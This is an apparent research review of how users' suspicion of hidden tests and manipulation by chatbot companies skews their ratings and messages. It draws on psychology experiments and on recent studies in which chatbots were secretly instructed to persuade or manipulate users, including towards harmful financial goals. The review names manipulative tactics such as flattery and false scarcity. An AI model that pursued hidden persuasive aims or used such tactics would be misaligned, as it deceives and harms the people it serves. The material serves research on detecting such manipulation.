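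The false details were mostly small. The woman who worried about reviewers named a different college in the same university system when she asked for career advice, and gave a false weight when she asked for a diet plan. She was later unconcerned about a leak because the weight was wrong anyway. Another participant used fake names. A false name probably does little harm to training, and a diet plan can still be a good answer for the weight the user typed. But a company that used such chats to estimate how many of its users are overweight would get the wrong number.

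Leaving out information can matter more. One Reddit user described by Noshin and colleagues had noticed that ChatGPT leaned towards whatever answer a question seemed to suggest. So the user stopped mentioning feeling unwell after eating bananas and asked about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead. This may well produce a more balanced answer, but it removes the symptom a careful adviser would most want to know. Anyone reviewing the chat would see a general question about fruit, and could reasonably rate a reply as good even if it never mentioned allergies.

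Other Reddit users gave ChatGPT business ideas they knew were weak to see whether it would object. Some sent the same prompt to Claude or Gemini for comparison, so one person's doubts about ChatGPT can put test messages into the records of three companies. The 8% figure for instructions against flattery is a rough estimate based on matching words in the posts. It describes people discussing flattery on Reddit, so the share among all users is probably much lower. In these discussions, positive feelings about ChatGPT's agreeable manner (10%) were about as common as serious concerns (9.5%).

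Users who test a chatbot aren't necessarily hostile to it. One of the 2023 interviewees, who often tried ChatGPT with "all kinds of wild things", wanted to protect the training data by excluding individual conversations that might make the AI "go insane". Interviewees disagreed about whether their messages were used for training. Ten thought that what they typed became training data, including two who seemed to picture a model that learned only from them, while eight thought it only helped the company judge the AI's answers. Someone who wants to mislead a company has to believe that their feedback reaches the model, and many people only vaguely understand how this happens.

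None of these studies asked whether people change their ratings when they suspect something. Shi and colleagues came closest by asking participants which of the two replies they preferred. Participants recognised the manipulation in 310 cases, and in 57 of those (18%) they still preferred the manipulative reply. For flattery, they did so in 8 of 25 cases, so a vote for a flattering answer doesn't show that the user was fooled.

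The study can't show how much of the other 82% was due to suspicion and how much to the quality of the replies. In these scenarios, one chatbot turned sexually explicit with a 14-year-old, and people would prefer a neutral reply to that whatever they thought about the chatbot's motives. The interviewers also asked whether either reply felt manipulative before asking which one people preferred, which may have discouraged them from choosing a reply they had just criticised.

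Participants said they would respond to manipulation in mild ways, such as checking facts elsewhere or telling the chatbot to stop advertising. Many doubted that users could do much, and one said the only option was to "not use it". These were plans for imaginary conversations, and nobody followed up to see what participants did in real ones.

### Careless feedback without suspicion

A simpler explanation for some skipped and random choices may be that the answers are hard to read. Young, who wants to help improve ChatGPT and has sent OpenAI detailed feedback before, complained on OpenAI's forum that the panes cut off a few characters at the edges on an iPad, so reading both answers means scrolling sideways repeatedly.

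The timing of these choices can be as bad as their layout. One appeared late at night in a temporary chat, while Young was asking about end-of-life planning and a father's Alzheimer's disease. Another appeared while Young was writing the complaint. Young guesses that frustrated users may be "actively sabotaging their feedback", but gives no example. *A/B test killing the vibe* makes a milder complaint, asking how to turn the tests off because they spoiled a pleasant conversation.

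A better layout would help users who choose at random because they can't read the panes, but not those who do so because they resent being tested. Young suggests a comment box, which could help to tell the two groups apart. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed early ChatGPT users and concluded in *Constraining Participation* that its feedback features encouraged simple, frequent comments on performance. There is no obvious button for objecting to the test itself.

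Young's complaint may not have reached the people who could act on it. According to an automated notice on the same forum, reproduced in *Why is OpenAI Community quietly unlisting legitimate technical feedback?*, the ChatGPT team doesn't monitor the forum.

### How many people opt out

There appears to be no public figure for the share of users who opt out of training at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or who use temporary chats. This is a serious gap, because the error from missing users depends on how many are missing as well as how different they are. Suppose 5% of users opt out and would dislike 60% of the answers they get, while everyone else dislikes 40%. The true rate of dislike is 41%, but the company records 40%. If 30% opt out, the true rate is 46%, and the error grows from one percentage point to six.

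The available evidence is about whether users know how their data is used and that they can opt out. In the 2023 interviews, 14 of the 19 participants had not heard of ChatGPT's opt-out. Opting out through the settings also turned off chat history, which put several people off. OpenAI offered a form that let users opt out and keep their history, but the link was in a help article and none of the participants had found it. OpenAI has since separated the two settings, so users can now opt out without losing their history. Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 3,270 UK adults and also found that many did not know how companies use their data or that they could opt out.

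Low awareness suggests opt-out rates were low too, at least when the researchers asked. It also means that people who do opt out are probably unusual, since they have to know the setting exists. A suspicious user who has never heard of it can still withhold details or stop using the chatbot, and neither will show up in a count of opt-outs.

### Concern and behaviour

People often say they are worried about privacy and then share sensitive information anyway. *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (Ive et al., 2024) discusses this "privacy paradox" in relation to chatbots. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% of respondents called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they doubted that their chats would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 27% their mental health.

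These answers are less contradictory than they look. Someone can consider a conversation sensitive because they discussed their health in it, yet they may have left out anything that identifies them. Others decide that the help is worth the risk, or that their information is already everywhere. Nine of the 19 people interviewed in 2023 said something like the latter. Tran and colleagues asked people what they discuss but didn't look at their chats, so the survey compares two kinds of self-report.

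Zhang and colleagues noticed that people who seemed unconcerned about privacy still removed names or gave false details, and suggested that this might be a "reverse privacy paradox". A company therefore can't rely on users' stated level of concern to tell whether they have changed what they type.

Even when a survey asks people directly what they share, their answers can be misleading. *PrivacySIM* (2026) reuses survey answers that Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025) collected for *AI is from the devil*, including those of 277 chatbot users who reported how often they shared ten kinds of personal data. They said they commonly shared details of their work and education, but rarely their passwords, criminal records, religion or political views. Some were no doubt being careful, but most people have no criminal record to disclose, and asking for help with a spreadsheet rarely requires mentioning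 one's religion.

*Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes* (Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh, 2025) found that the worries users discussed on r/ChatGPT shifted with new technology and major events. If behaviour shifts too, users could give more false details and withhold more facts in the weeks after a story such as the one about contractors reading ChatGPT conversations. A survey from a quieter month would miss that increase.

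## Research participants who suspect deception

Psychologists have worried since the 1960s about participants who try to work out what an experiment is for, and economists forbid deception in their experiments partly for this reason. Laboratory experiments in both fields provide records of how suspicious and trusting people behaved in the same situation, which surveys of chatbot users don't.

### Demand characteristics and participant roles

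Martin Orne, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, asked acquaintances either to do him a favour or to take part in a short experiment, then asked those who agreed to do five push-ups. The first group typically asked "Why?" and the second asked "Where?" *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) also describes a search for a task so pointless that participants would refuse it. In one version, people added up rows of random digits, 224 sums to a sheet, then picked up a card that told them to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. They kept going for hours, and later explained the task as an endurance test or something similar. The groups had only three or four people each, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement.

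Orne concluded that people want to be "good subjects". They look for the hypothesis and, often without realising it, act in a way that confirms it. The cues they use are called *demand characteristics*, and include campus rumours, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the researcher expects a change. Orne suspected that cues influence people most when they aren't obvious. People who notice exactly what the researcher wants may overcorrect in an effort to be honest. If the cues are ambiguous, people make different guesses and their behaviour shows no clear pattern.

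Other psychologists described less helpful roles. In 1966 Masling wrote about participants who work out the hypothesis to spoil the study, behavior that became known as the "screw-you effect". Apprehensive participants worry about how the researcher will judge them and try to look good. Faithful participants follow the instructions even if they suspect something. The same suspicion can therefore produce opposite errors, or none. A ChatGPT user who thinks OpenAI is testing shorter answers might rate them highly to be helpful, mark them down out of spite, or judge them honestly.

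Participants who suspect deception may not say so when asked. They know that admitting they saw through a study may disqualify their data, and the researcher doesn't want to lose the data either. Orne called this a "pact of ignorance".

### Kelman's warning and the economists' ban

Orne found that students often distrusted psychologists even when the psychologists were honest. In 1967 the social psychologist Herbert Kelman warned that deception would make potential participants "increasingly distrustful of us", and that the more research psychologists did, the harder research would become.

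Psychologists went on deceiving people anyway. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *Deception in Experiments* (2008), report that 73% of articles in one leading social psychology journal involved deception in 1978, and that at least a third still did in the 1990s. Yet they conclude that Kelman's prediction didn't come true, possibly because psychology departments keep replacing their participants. In a 1989 survey of 242 US departments, 93% recruited from introductory courses, which have new students each year, most of whom haven't taken part in an experiment before.

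Experimental economists took the opposite approach and informally banned deception. They pay participants based on their decisions, which only works if participants believe the stated rules. Economists therefore treat a reputation for honesty as a shared resource. A researcher who lies gets a more convenient experiment, but leaves everyone who later recruits from the same pool with more suspicious participants. *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban on Deception* (2015) reports that the ban is effective, since studies that use explicit deception almost never get funded or published.

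The ban is clearer about false statements than about omissions. *What is considered deception in experimental economics* describes omitting potentially relevant information as a "gray area". Hertwig and Ortmann found wide agreement that keeping the hypothesis secret is not deception, but no agreement about whether it is deceptive to study people who don't know the study has begun. An A/B test that users aren't told about falls into this disputed category.

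### What suspicion does to results

The largest body of evidence on suspicion comes from experiments on conformity. In the classic version, several people who secretly work for the researcher give the same wrong answer, and the researcher records whether the participant goes along with them. Hertwig and Ortmann found 14 conformity studies that compared suspicious participants with unsuspicious ones. The suspicious participants conformed less in ten of the studies, mostly by a medium or large margin, and about as much in the other four. Between 20% and 83% of participants were suspicious in the studies that reported the rate.

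In a 1966 study by Allen, 30 of the 120 participants were suspicious. They conformed 12% of the time, against 26% for the others. If they would otherwise have behaved like everyone else, their suspicion lowered the average by

$$0.25 \times (26 - 12) = 3.5$$

percentage points. The error in an average is the share of people who are suspicious multiplied by how much suspicion changes their behaviour. With the same change in behaviour but only 1% of people suspicious, the error would be 0.14 points.

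These comparisons may exaggerate the effect. Independent-minded people may be both more suspicious and less inclined to conform. The researchers also usually asked about suspicion afterwards, when someone who had resisted the group may find it easy to say they had seen through the trick.

A better design is to create the suspicion deliberately. Hertwig and Ortmann found eight studies that had given participants advance information about deception. Vague warnings that researchers might mislead people mostly had no effect, whereas specific warnings often changed behaviour, though in directions that are hard to predict. In a 1987 conformity study by Finney, participants gave an average of 4.1 conforming answers if they had learned that the researcher *would* deceive them, 2.3 if they had learned that the researcher *might*, and 1.9 if they had received no such information. The increase in conformity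 after a definite warning is the opposite of the pattern in the 14 studies.

Golding and Lichtenstein (1970) showed how misleading self-reports of suspicion can be. They gave people false readings of their own heart rate, which tends to change what people say they like, and had an accomplice warn some of them about the trick. The warning made no significant difference. But participants who later admitted knowing about the trick showed no effect of the false readings, while everyone else, including any who knew and kept quiet, showed a substantial one. A survey asking chatbot users whether they suspect a test would identify only users who are willing to admit it, and those users may behave differently from others who keep their suspicion to themselves.

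Personal experience of deception seems to matter more than hearing about it, at least when the new situation resembles the old one. Brock and Becker (1966) ran two experiments in a row and varied how fully they explained the first before starting the second. Compliance in the second was 10% among people given a full explanation, compared with 50% among those given a partial one or none. The difference appeared only when the two experiments shared an obvious feature.

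Participants can also suspect that real events are staged. During a mock-jury study that MacCoun and Kerr described in 1987, one of the six jurors had an epileptic seizure. Three of the other five said they had wondered whether it was real, and two looked for hidden observers while helping.

By contrast, the Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* summarises a study of several tasks and groups of participants in which suspicion had no detectable effect on behaviour. In a Bayesian analysis, no effect was more than 30 times as likely as an effect. These results may be compatible with the earlier ones. A conformity experiment stops working once the participant realises that the other people are acting, but in many other tasks a suspicious person has no particular reason to choose differently. This would also explain why specific tip-offs affect behaviour more than vague warnings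 do.

### A randomised study of deceived participants

Economists had mostly argued about their ban on deception without testing it, since a test requires deceiving people. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008) tested it in *To deceive or not to deceive*, with 261 people at a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. Everyone played a game in which one player sends money to another, the amount triples, and the second player decides how much to return. In five sessions, participants played each other. In the other five, participants believed they had a human partner but were playing a computer program that imitated earlier players, and the researchers told them so at the end.

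Two to three weeks later, a different researcher invited everyone to what looked like an unrelated experiment and offered an extra $10 for coming. The 142 people who returned divided $20 between themselves and a stranger, chose between pairs of lotteries, and played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray.

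| Outcome | Not deceived | Deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Returned (everyone) | 58% | 51% |
| Returned (women) | 66% | 43% |
| Returned (men) | 48% | 65% |
| Average kept out of $20 | $14.58 | $14.92 |
| Betrayed the other player | 65% | 68% |
| Made inconsistent lottery choices | 2.6% | 13.8% |

The overall difference in return rates is small enough that it could be due to chance. The difference among women is large and remains significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons the researchers made, but the apparent increase among men does not. Deceived participants who were also unlucky seemed less likely to come back. When the computer happened to pick the final round for payment, which usually paid least, 40% of deceived participants returned, compared with 62% of the others, but this difference isn't significant after the correction.

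The lottery result is the most relevant to chatbot ratings. Participants made ten choices between a safer lottery and a riskier one that became steadily more attractive, so a consistent person would switch from safe to risky at most once. Nine of the 65 deceived participants switched back and forth, compared with two of the other 77. Jamison and colleagues suggest that the deceived participants had stopped taking the exercise seriously. Another explanation they offer is that people who didn't fully understand the deception were more likely both to return and to find the lotteries confusing. After correction, the evidence for inconsistency holds up only among women, and only at a lenient threshold.

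Jamison and colleagues showed these results to psychologists and economists, and both groups thought the data supported what they already believed. The best-supported result concerns who came back. The return rate fell by 23 points among women and rose by 16 points among men, and these changes nearly cancelled out. A chatbot company could face similar selection bias from users who leave, and could easily miss it by looking only at the total number of returning users.

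### Telling people the hypothesis

Recent experiments test the related worry that people who know what a researcher hopes to find will supply it. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people. In one, participants chose between news stories from different outlets, and the researchers expected them to favour outlets friendly to their own party. Some participants received no explanation, some got a hint about the hypothesis, and others read it outright. The researchers then compared the size of the effect among informed and uninformed participants.

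Knowing the hypothesis made no consistent difference. Even offering people 25 cents to answer as the researchers hoped changed the results only in some experiments, and not on average. In one early survey, telling people the hypothesis seemed to make them slightly less likely to confirm it, as Orne might have predicted, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment.

Demand effects may have been small because many participants barely read the questions. About a third of the uninformed group could pick the right hypothesis from a list, and stating it outright in the first survey raised that share by only 14 to 19 percentage points. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, presents this inattention as an objection to the study. If participants were inattentive, the result is less reassuring for chatbots,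 whose users may read a reply closely because they need it, though they may still pay little attention to a rating box.

More recent work also finds small effects. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a dishonest researcher could fake a result by giving opposite hints to the two groups in an experiment. The tests covered four well-known results, in a laboratory and on two online platforms, and the hints never eliminated or reversed a result. A review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

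These studies mostly measure how far people go to help a researcher. They are weaker evidence about people who think the researcher is lying, because those people may not believe the stated hypothesis.

### Bounding the effect

Researchers who can't remove these cues can try to measure how much the cues could matter. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) tell some participants that the researchers expect them to give, work or invest more than they normally would, and tell others that the researchers expect less. If these hints are stronger than any cue already in the experiment, people's natural behaviour should lie between the two groups' results.

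Let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be the average choices people would naturally make in two versions of an experiment, and let $a^-$ and $a^+$ be the averages after a hint to do less or more. The method assumes that $a^- \le a \le a^+$ in each version, so the true difference between versions must satisfy

$$a_1^- - a_0^+ \;\le\; a_1 - a_0 \;\le\; a_1^+ - a_0^-$$

Suppose people decide how much of $10 to give a stranger, who knows about the decision in version 0 but not in version 1. They would give $4 either way, but they guess that the researcher wants generosity in version 0 and selfishness in version 1, so they give $5 in version 0 and nothing in version 1. The researcher sees a $5 drop that comes entirely from the guessing. Now suppose that hints about what the researcher wants can move the average gift to $3 or $6 in version 0, and to $0 or $5 in version 1. The true difference then lies between a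 $6 drop (from $6 to $0) and a $2 rise (from $3 to $5). This range includes zero, so the researcher can't conclude that the stranger's knowledge matters.

De Quidt and colleagues applied the method to 11 standard tasks with about 19,000 online participants. When the message only stated what the researchers expected, the "more" and "less" groups differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. When it said that a particular choice would "do us a favor", they differed by about 0.6. So people can respond to a researcher's wishes, but the subtler cues in an ordinary experiment probably don't move them much. In one task, people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, either for no extra money or for one cent per 100 points. Payment increased effort by 0.67 to 0.75 standard deviations under the milder messages and by 0.23 to 1.21 under the stronger ones, so guesses about the researchers'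 wishes couldn't explain the whole effect of payment.

The method can still work if a few people do the opposite of what the researcher asks. When de Quidt and colleagues gave the same people a task before and after a strong hint, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change and only 5% moved the other way. But the method fails if participants routinely second-guess what researchers say, which limits its use with suspicious chatbot users. For example, a company might tell half its users that it expects them to prefer answer A, and the other half that it expects them to prefer answer B. If trusting users followed the hint and an equal number of distrustful users did the reverse, the two halves would vote the same way overall. The company would then wrongly conclude that hints don't influence its users' choices.

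### Differences between laboratories and chatbots

The laboratory evidence suggests that suspicion should affect chatbot ratings more than the messages people write. Someone who needs a working spreadsheet formula is worse off if they describe the wrong spreadsheet, but they lose nothing by giving a careless or spiteful thumbs-down. People who are only curious or bored have less to lose from a bad answer, so they are probably more likely to send test messages than people with a deadline.

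Users should be less cooperative than paid research participants because they aren't being paid. The online workers in the bounding experiments needed an approval rating above 95% to take part, so they could lose future work by annoying a researcher. Chatbot users face no such penalty, and those who pay for a subscription may feel the company owes them something. Fewer users should distort their answers to please the company, and more should feel free to leave or to rate out of spite. Some, such as the ChatGPT user who wanted to keep strange conversations out of the training data, may still act like Orne's good subjects.

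Most users probably don't think about experiments while chatting, which should make the effect much weaker than in a laboratory. Laboratory participants know they are in a study and wonder what it is about, whereas chatbot users, like the people in the Facebook and Reddit experiments, receive no invitation to take part. Those who do become suspicious usually have to guess the experiment's purpose, so they are unlikely to respond in the same way unless a specific theory spreads. For example, after users worked out that emotional messages could trigger ChatGPT's safety router, anyone who had read about it knew what to type to cause or avoid a switch to another model.

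The effect should be stronger in people who return every day. A psychology department gets new students each year, but a chatbot company wants to keep its users, including those who have caught it running a test. Their next conversation also takes place in the same window as the last one, and in Brock and Becker's study, this kind of similarity made earlier deception carry over.

Users who aren't debriefed may never learn about a test, in which case they can't resent the deception. In Brock and Becker's study, it was the full explanation that made people less compliant. But without a debriefing, nobody corrects users who wrongly suspect a test, so their false belief can last for months. Many researchers also use the debriefing to ask participants about suspicion, which lets them analyse suspicious participants separately. A chatbot company usually has no such opportunity, and *On the (Mis)Use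 of Deception in Web-Based Research* points out that even online researchers can lose it, because participants can close the browser.

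## Experiments that tell people what an AI system is doing

Participants in psychology experiments who suspected a trick usually had to guess what it was. Some recent experiments with AI systems instead tell randomly chosen participants what the system is doing and compare them with people who don't know. Two of these experiments use a chatbot with a hidden aim, so they are the closest available evidence on how a suspicious user behaves in a chat. The others use a system that learns from people's choices, and participants have no particular reason to distrust it.

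### A chatbot with its instructions on display

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. They ran the experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before an EU rule began requiring companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. They tested whether such a notice changes anything, and whether revealing the chatbot's purpose changes more.

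Each participant rated one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, chatted with the chatbot, and rated the policy again. The survey introduced the chat as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy". The chatbot had instructions to lead with facts and research, and not to reveal that its goal was to persuade. One group received no further information. Another saw an "AI generated" label before and during the chat. The last group saw the label, the position the chatbot would argue for, and its instructions, including the one not to reveal its goal. The server running the chatbot had no record of who was in which group, so the chatbot couldn't adapt to what people had read.

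| | No information | AI label | Label and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the policy (0–100 scale) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Participants who used an explicit phrase of disagreement | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Average agreement with "I feel deceived" (1–7 scale) | 1.78 | 1.74 | 2.02 |
| Participants who dropped out | 6.3% | 8.2% | 8.1% |

The label made no difference, probably because people already knew they were talking with an AI. In the group without a label, 98% said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot, and 29.5% remembered a label that didn't exist. Surveys that ask chatbot users what a company told them may also pick up false memories. The instructions gave people new information and cut the chatbot's influence roughly in half. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies.

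The usual explanation is *persuasion knowledge*, which Friestad and Wright proposed in 1994 to describe how consumers cope with advertising. It means recognising that someone is trying to persuade you, and how. Once people see a message as a persuasion attempt, a statistic that seemed like useful background looks like something the speaker picked in order to win. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured this recognition on a scale from 1 to 7, and it was 0.71 points higher among people who had seen the instructions than among those who had seen only the label. The people who had seen the instructions also reported looking for flaws and arguing back in their heads more. The survey asked about all this after the second policy rating, so it can't prove that recognition came before resistance, but the results fit that order.

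People who had read the instructions were surprisingly calm about them. Their average agreement that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them was about 3.2 out of 7, compared with about 2.6 in the group with no information. Both averages were below the midpoint of 4, so even people who had read that the chatbot had orders to change their opinion and hide the fact leaned, on average, towards saying it had not tried to manipulate them. Their anger barely rose. They felt about five points colder towards the chatbot, on a scale of 100, than people who had seen only the label, and they supported somewhat stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. This suggests that spiteful feedback is an unusual response to learning about a hidden aim, at least when the topic is a policy and not something personal.

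The effect on the conversations is more relevant to chatbot companies. Participants had to send two messages and could send up to six. Those who knew the chatbot's aim sent slightly more than those given no information (an average of 3.4 against 3.0), spent longer in the chat, and were about twice as likely to use a phrase such as "not convinced". They also enjoyed the conversation slightly less. A company that treated longer conversations as a sign of satisfaction would wrongly conclude that these people were more satisfied, though it might notice the mistake from their ratings.

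The size of the effect depends on how many people take the information in. Only 79.1% of the group that saw the instructions could recall this afterwards, and 1.4% of the label group wrongly reported seeing them too, so the disclosure raised recall by 77.7 percentage points. If it had no effect on people who didn't recall it, the effect on those who did was

$$\frac{6.66}{0.777} \approx 8.6$$

points, instead of the average of 6.66 across everyone in this version of the analysis. Chatbot users who only half-remember a news story about hidden tests should similarly react less than those who have read it closely.

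The experiment is weak evidence about whether disclosure makes people leave. Of the 1,025 people who reached a disclosure page, ten who saw the instructions and five who saw only the label quit before the chat began. These numbers are too small to show a difference, and quitting also meant leaving a paid study. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that people in a real campaign could ignore the chatbot. The researchers also chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been fairly persuasive. They tested only a single conversation, so repeated disclosures might have less effect.

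### Warnings in the middle of a chat

Users who become suspicious usually do so partway through a conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They recruited 488 people in the United States to ask a chatbot for advice on a topic of their choice. The chatbot had secret instructions to push them towards a harmful goal. For example, if someone asked about managing money, it might steer them towards high-risk decisions. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority.

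For 238 of the participants, an interface called DISARM interrupted the conversation after the chatbot's third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, small tags marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking a tag highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, and explained the hidden incentive behind it. The other 250 participants talked to the same chatbot without warnings.

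Before and after the chat, participants rated how true they thought a related statement was, from 0 to 100. The unwarned group moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, and the warned group moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their answers, so the warnings did not leave people generally unsure of their views.

The warned group also rated the chatbot lower on everything the researchers asked about. On scales from 1 to 7, trust in its good intentions was 3.51, compared with 5.02 in the other group, and its rating for being ethical was 2.81, compared with 4.59. A warning about manipulation ought to affect those ratings, but the chatbot's rating for being capable was also a full point lower, at 4.09 compared with 5.09, although both groups used the same model with the same instructions. People who lose trust in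 a chatbot's motives seem to mark down its ability too, so a company could mistake distrust for a loss of quality.

Part of this gap may reflect real differences between the conversations. The chatbot had instructions to back off when people resisted, so the warned group may have received different replies. A second set of ratings avoids this problem. After the first set, the researchers told everyone what the chatbot had been trying to do and asked them to rate its advice again.

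| Average rating of the advice (1–7) | Unwarned, before being told | Unwarned, after | Warned, before being told | Warned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Would act on some of it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

The unwarned participants rated the same conversation before and after learning about the hidden goal, so the main change was in what they knew. Their accuracy rating fell by about one point and their helpfulness rating by about two-thirds of a point. This is the best evidence in either chatbot experiment that people's beliefs about a system's motives can change how they rate the same answer. It may overstate the effect, though, because participants who were asked the same question again right after the revelation could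 easily guess that their ratings were expected to change (a demand characteristic). Nobody rated the advice twice without learning about the hidden goal, so the size of this problem is unknown.

By the end, both groups knew about the hidden goal, yet the warned group still gave lower ratings. Seeing the tactics as they happened may have been more convincing than hearing about them later. Participants may also have stayed close to their first ratings to be consistent. Either way, a user who suspects a test while it is running would probably give lower ratings than one who first reads about it in the news months later.

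Participants also came to distrust AI assistants in general, not only the chatbot that gave them reason to. Between the start and end of the study, their agreement that such assistants are honest about what they are trying to do fell from 5.03 to 4.52 in the unwarned group and from 4.83 to 4.26 in the warned group. Both ratings came from the same session, so the drop may have been brief. If it lasts, one company's hidden experiment could lower the ratings that users give to a competitor's chatbot.

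### What the warned users wrote

Smith and colleagues sorted all 1,927 messages from the warned group by what each message did. A message could belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

| What the message did | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carried on without resistance | 40.5% | "Ok thank you, that could be helpful" |
| Argued with the content | 28.4% | "Provide citations." |
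| Tried to redirect the chatbot | 24.0% | "what are the other ways?" |
| Expressed disbelief, unease or anger | 7.0% | "I am not sure I believe you" |
| Confronted the motive | 4.6% | "are you trying to manipulate me" |

People disputed what the chatbot said roughly six times as often as they questioned why it was saying it. Only eight messages told it to stop manipulating them. In a company's logs, most of this resistance would look like ordinary dissatisfaction. Researchers already count messages such as requests for sources or other options as implicit feedback, but these requests don't show that the user has stopped trusting the chatbot. A company that searched its logs for accusations of manipulation would therefore miss most of the messages from suspicious users pushing back.

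The 4.6% is a share of messages, and the share of participants who confronted the chatbot could be much larger. If each of those roughly 89 messages came from a different person, 37% of the 238 participants would have confronted it at least once.

However, the 40.5% probably understates how common resistance was after the warning. It includes messages sent before the notice appeared, roughly three of the eight or so that each person sent, when most people had little reason to resist. Smith and colleagues did not sort the unwarned group's messages, so their figures can't be used to measure how much the warnings changed what people wrote. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a much cruder measure, a fixed list of phrases, but their comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence that knowing about a hidden aim makes people disagree more.

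Among participants who were warned, those who went along with the chatbot more often also tended to shift their beliefs further towards its goal. The correlation was weak, at 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation between people. Confronting the chatbot about its motives was not reliably linked to the direction in which beliefs shifted. These results don't show that arguing back protects people, since stubborn people may both argue more and change their minds less.

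The experiment also could not show whether participants would have closed the window, which may be the most natural response to a manipulative chatbot, because they had to send at least seven messages. Smith and colleagues recommend that future studies let people leave freely and record when and why they do. A warned user who stays writes several messages of disagreement that the company can learn from. If the user leaves, the company gets only a short conversation, which could equally have come from someone who got what they needed.

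### Justified and false suspicion

Suspicion is justified if the hidden test, probing or manipulation is really happening, and false if it isn't. Both kinds may feel the same to the user, but they affect the data differently. Smith and colleagues' chatbot really was trying to lead people towards harmful goals, so an average ethics rating of 2.81 is arguably more accurate than one of 4.59, and warning people probably improved the ratings. If the chatbot had been honest, the same drop would have made the ratings less accurate.

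It is harder to say who was right in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Their chatbot hid its aim but argued mainly with facts and research, so some of the 12.6-point shift may have been reasonable learning. Participants who discounted a true claim because of its source could have ended up less informed than those who did not know about the chatbot's instructions.

Both experiments used only persuasive or manipulative chatbots, so neither measured false suspicion. To measure it, researchers would need to add an honest chatbot and warn some of its users but not others. Any difference between those two groups would be an error caused by the warning. Many economists would refuse to lie to people by telling them that an honest chatbot is manipulating them. Researchers could instead truthfully tell one group that some of the chatbots in the study have a hidden aim, and say nothing about hidden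 aims to the other.

Without such an experiment, the effect of false suspicion is unknown. It could well be weaker, because DISARM kept pointing to real examples of manipulation, while a user who wrongly suspects a chatbot gets no such confirmation and may lose interest after a few harmless replies. But the suspicion could also sustain itself, because a user who is looking for manipulation can mistake ordinary politeness for flattery and any follow-up question for a probe.

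Recognising manipulation from the text alone is difficult even for people who study it. Two of the DISARM researchers independently labelled 100 of the chatbot's replies, and their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on a measure called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two people agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, so a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For example, if two people each flag half of the replies, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.4 means that they agree 70% of the time. When a language model did the labelling, its kappa with the two researchers was at most 0.11. The team instead took the tags from the chatbot's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply. Users of a real chatbot can't see such a plan, so they will probably make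 many mistakes, both seeing tactics that aren't there and missing ones that are.

Without help, people seem more likely to miss real manipulation than to object to it. The unwarned DISARM users rated the chatbot's intentions 5.02 out of 7 on average, although it was working against them. Smith and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions. Whether people notice manipulation also depends on how obvious it is. When the DISARM team tested an earlier version of the chatbot on 12 people, it was often so blatant that they recognised its intent on their own. One described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". The team made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment.

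If this pattern holds for deployed chatbots, users' suspicion will depend more on visible cues, such as an odd question or a sudden change of tone, than on whether anyone is manipulating them. An honest but clumsy chatbot could get lower ratings than a subtly manipulative one. If a company trained its next model on those ratings, it would reward subtle manipulation.

### Bargaining with an AI that learns

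People can also change their feedback simply because they know a system will learn from it, even if they distrust no one. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) tested this in five experiments with the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers that seem unfair. Participants who knew their choices would train an AI to make offers changed their behaviour to teach it fairness, even when they could not benefit from the training themselves.

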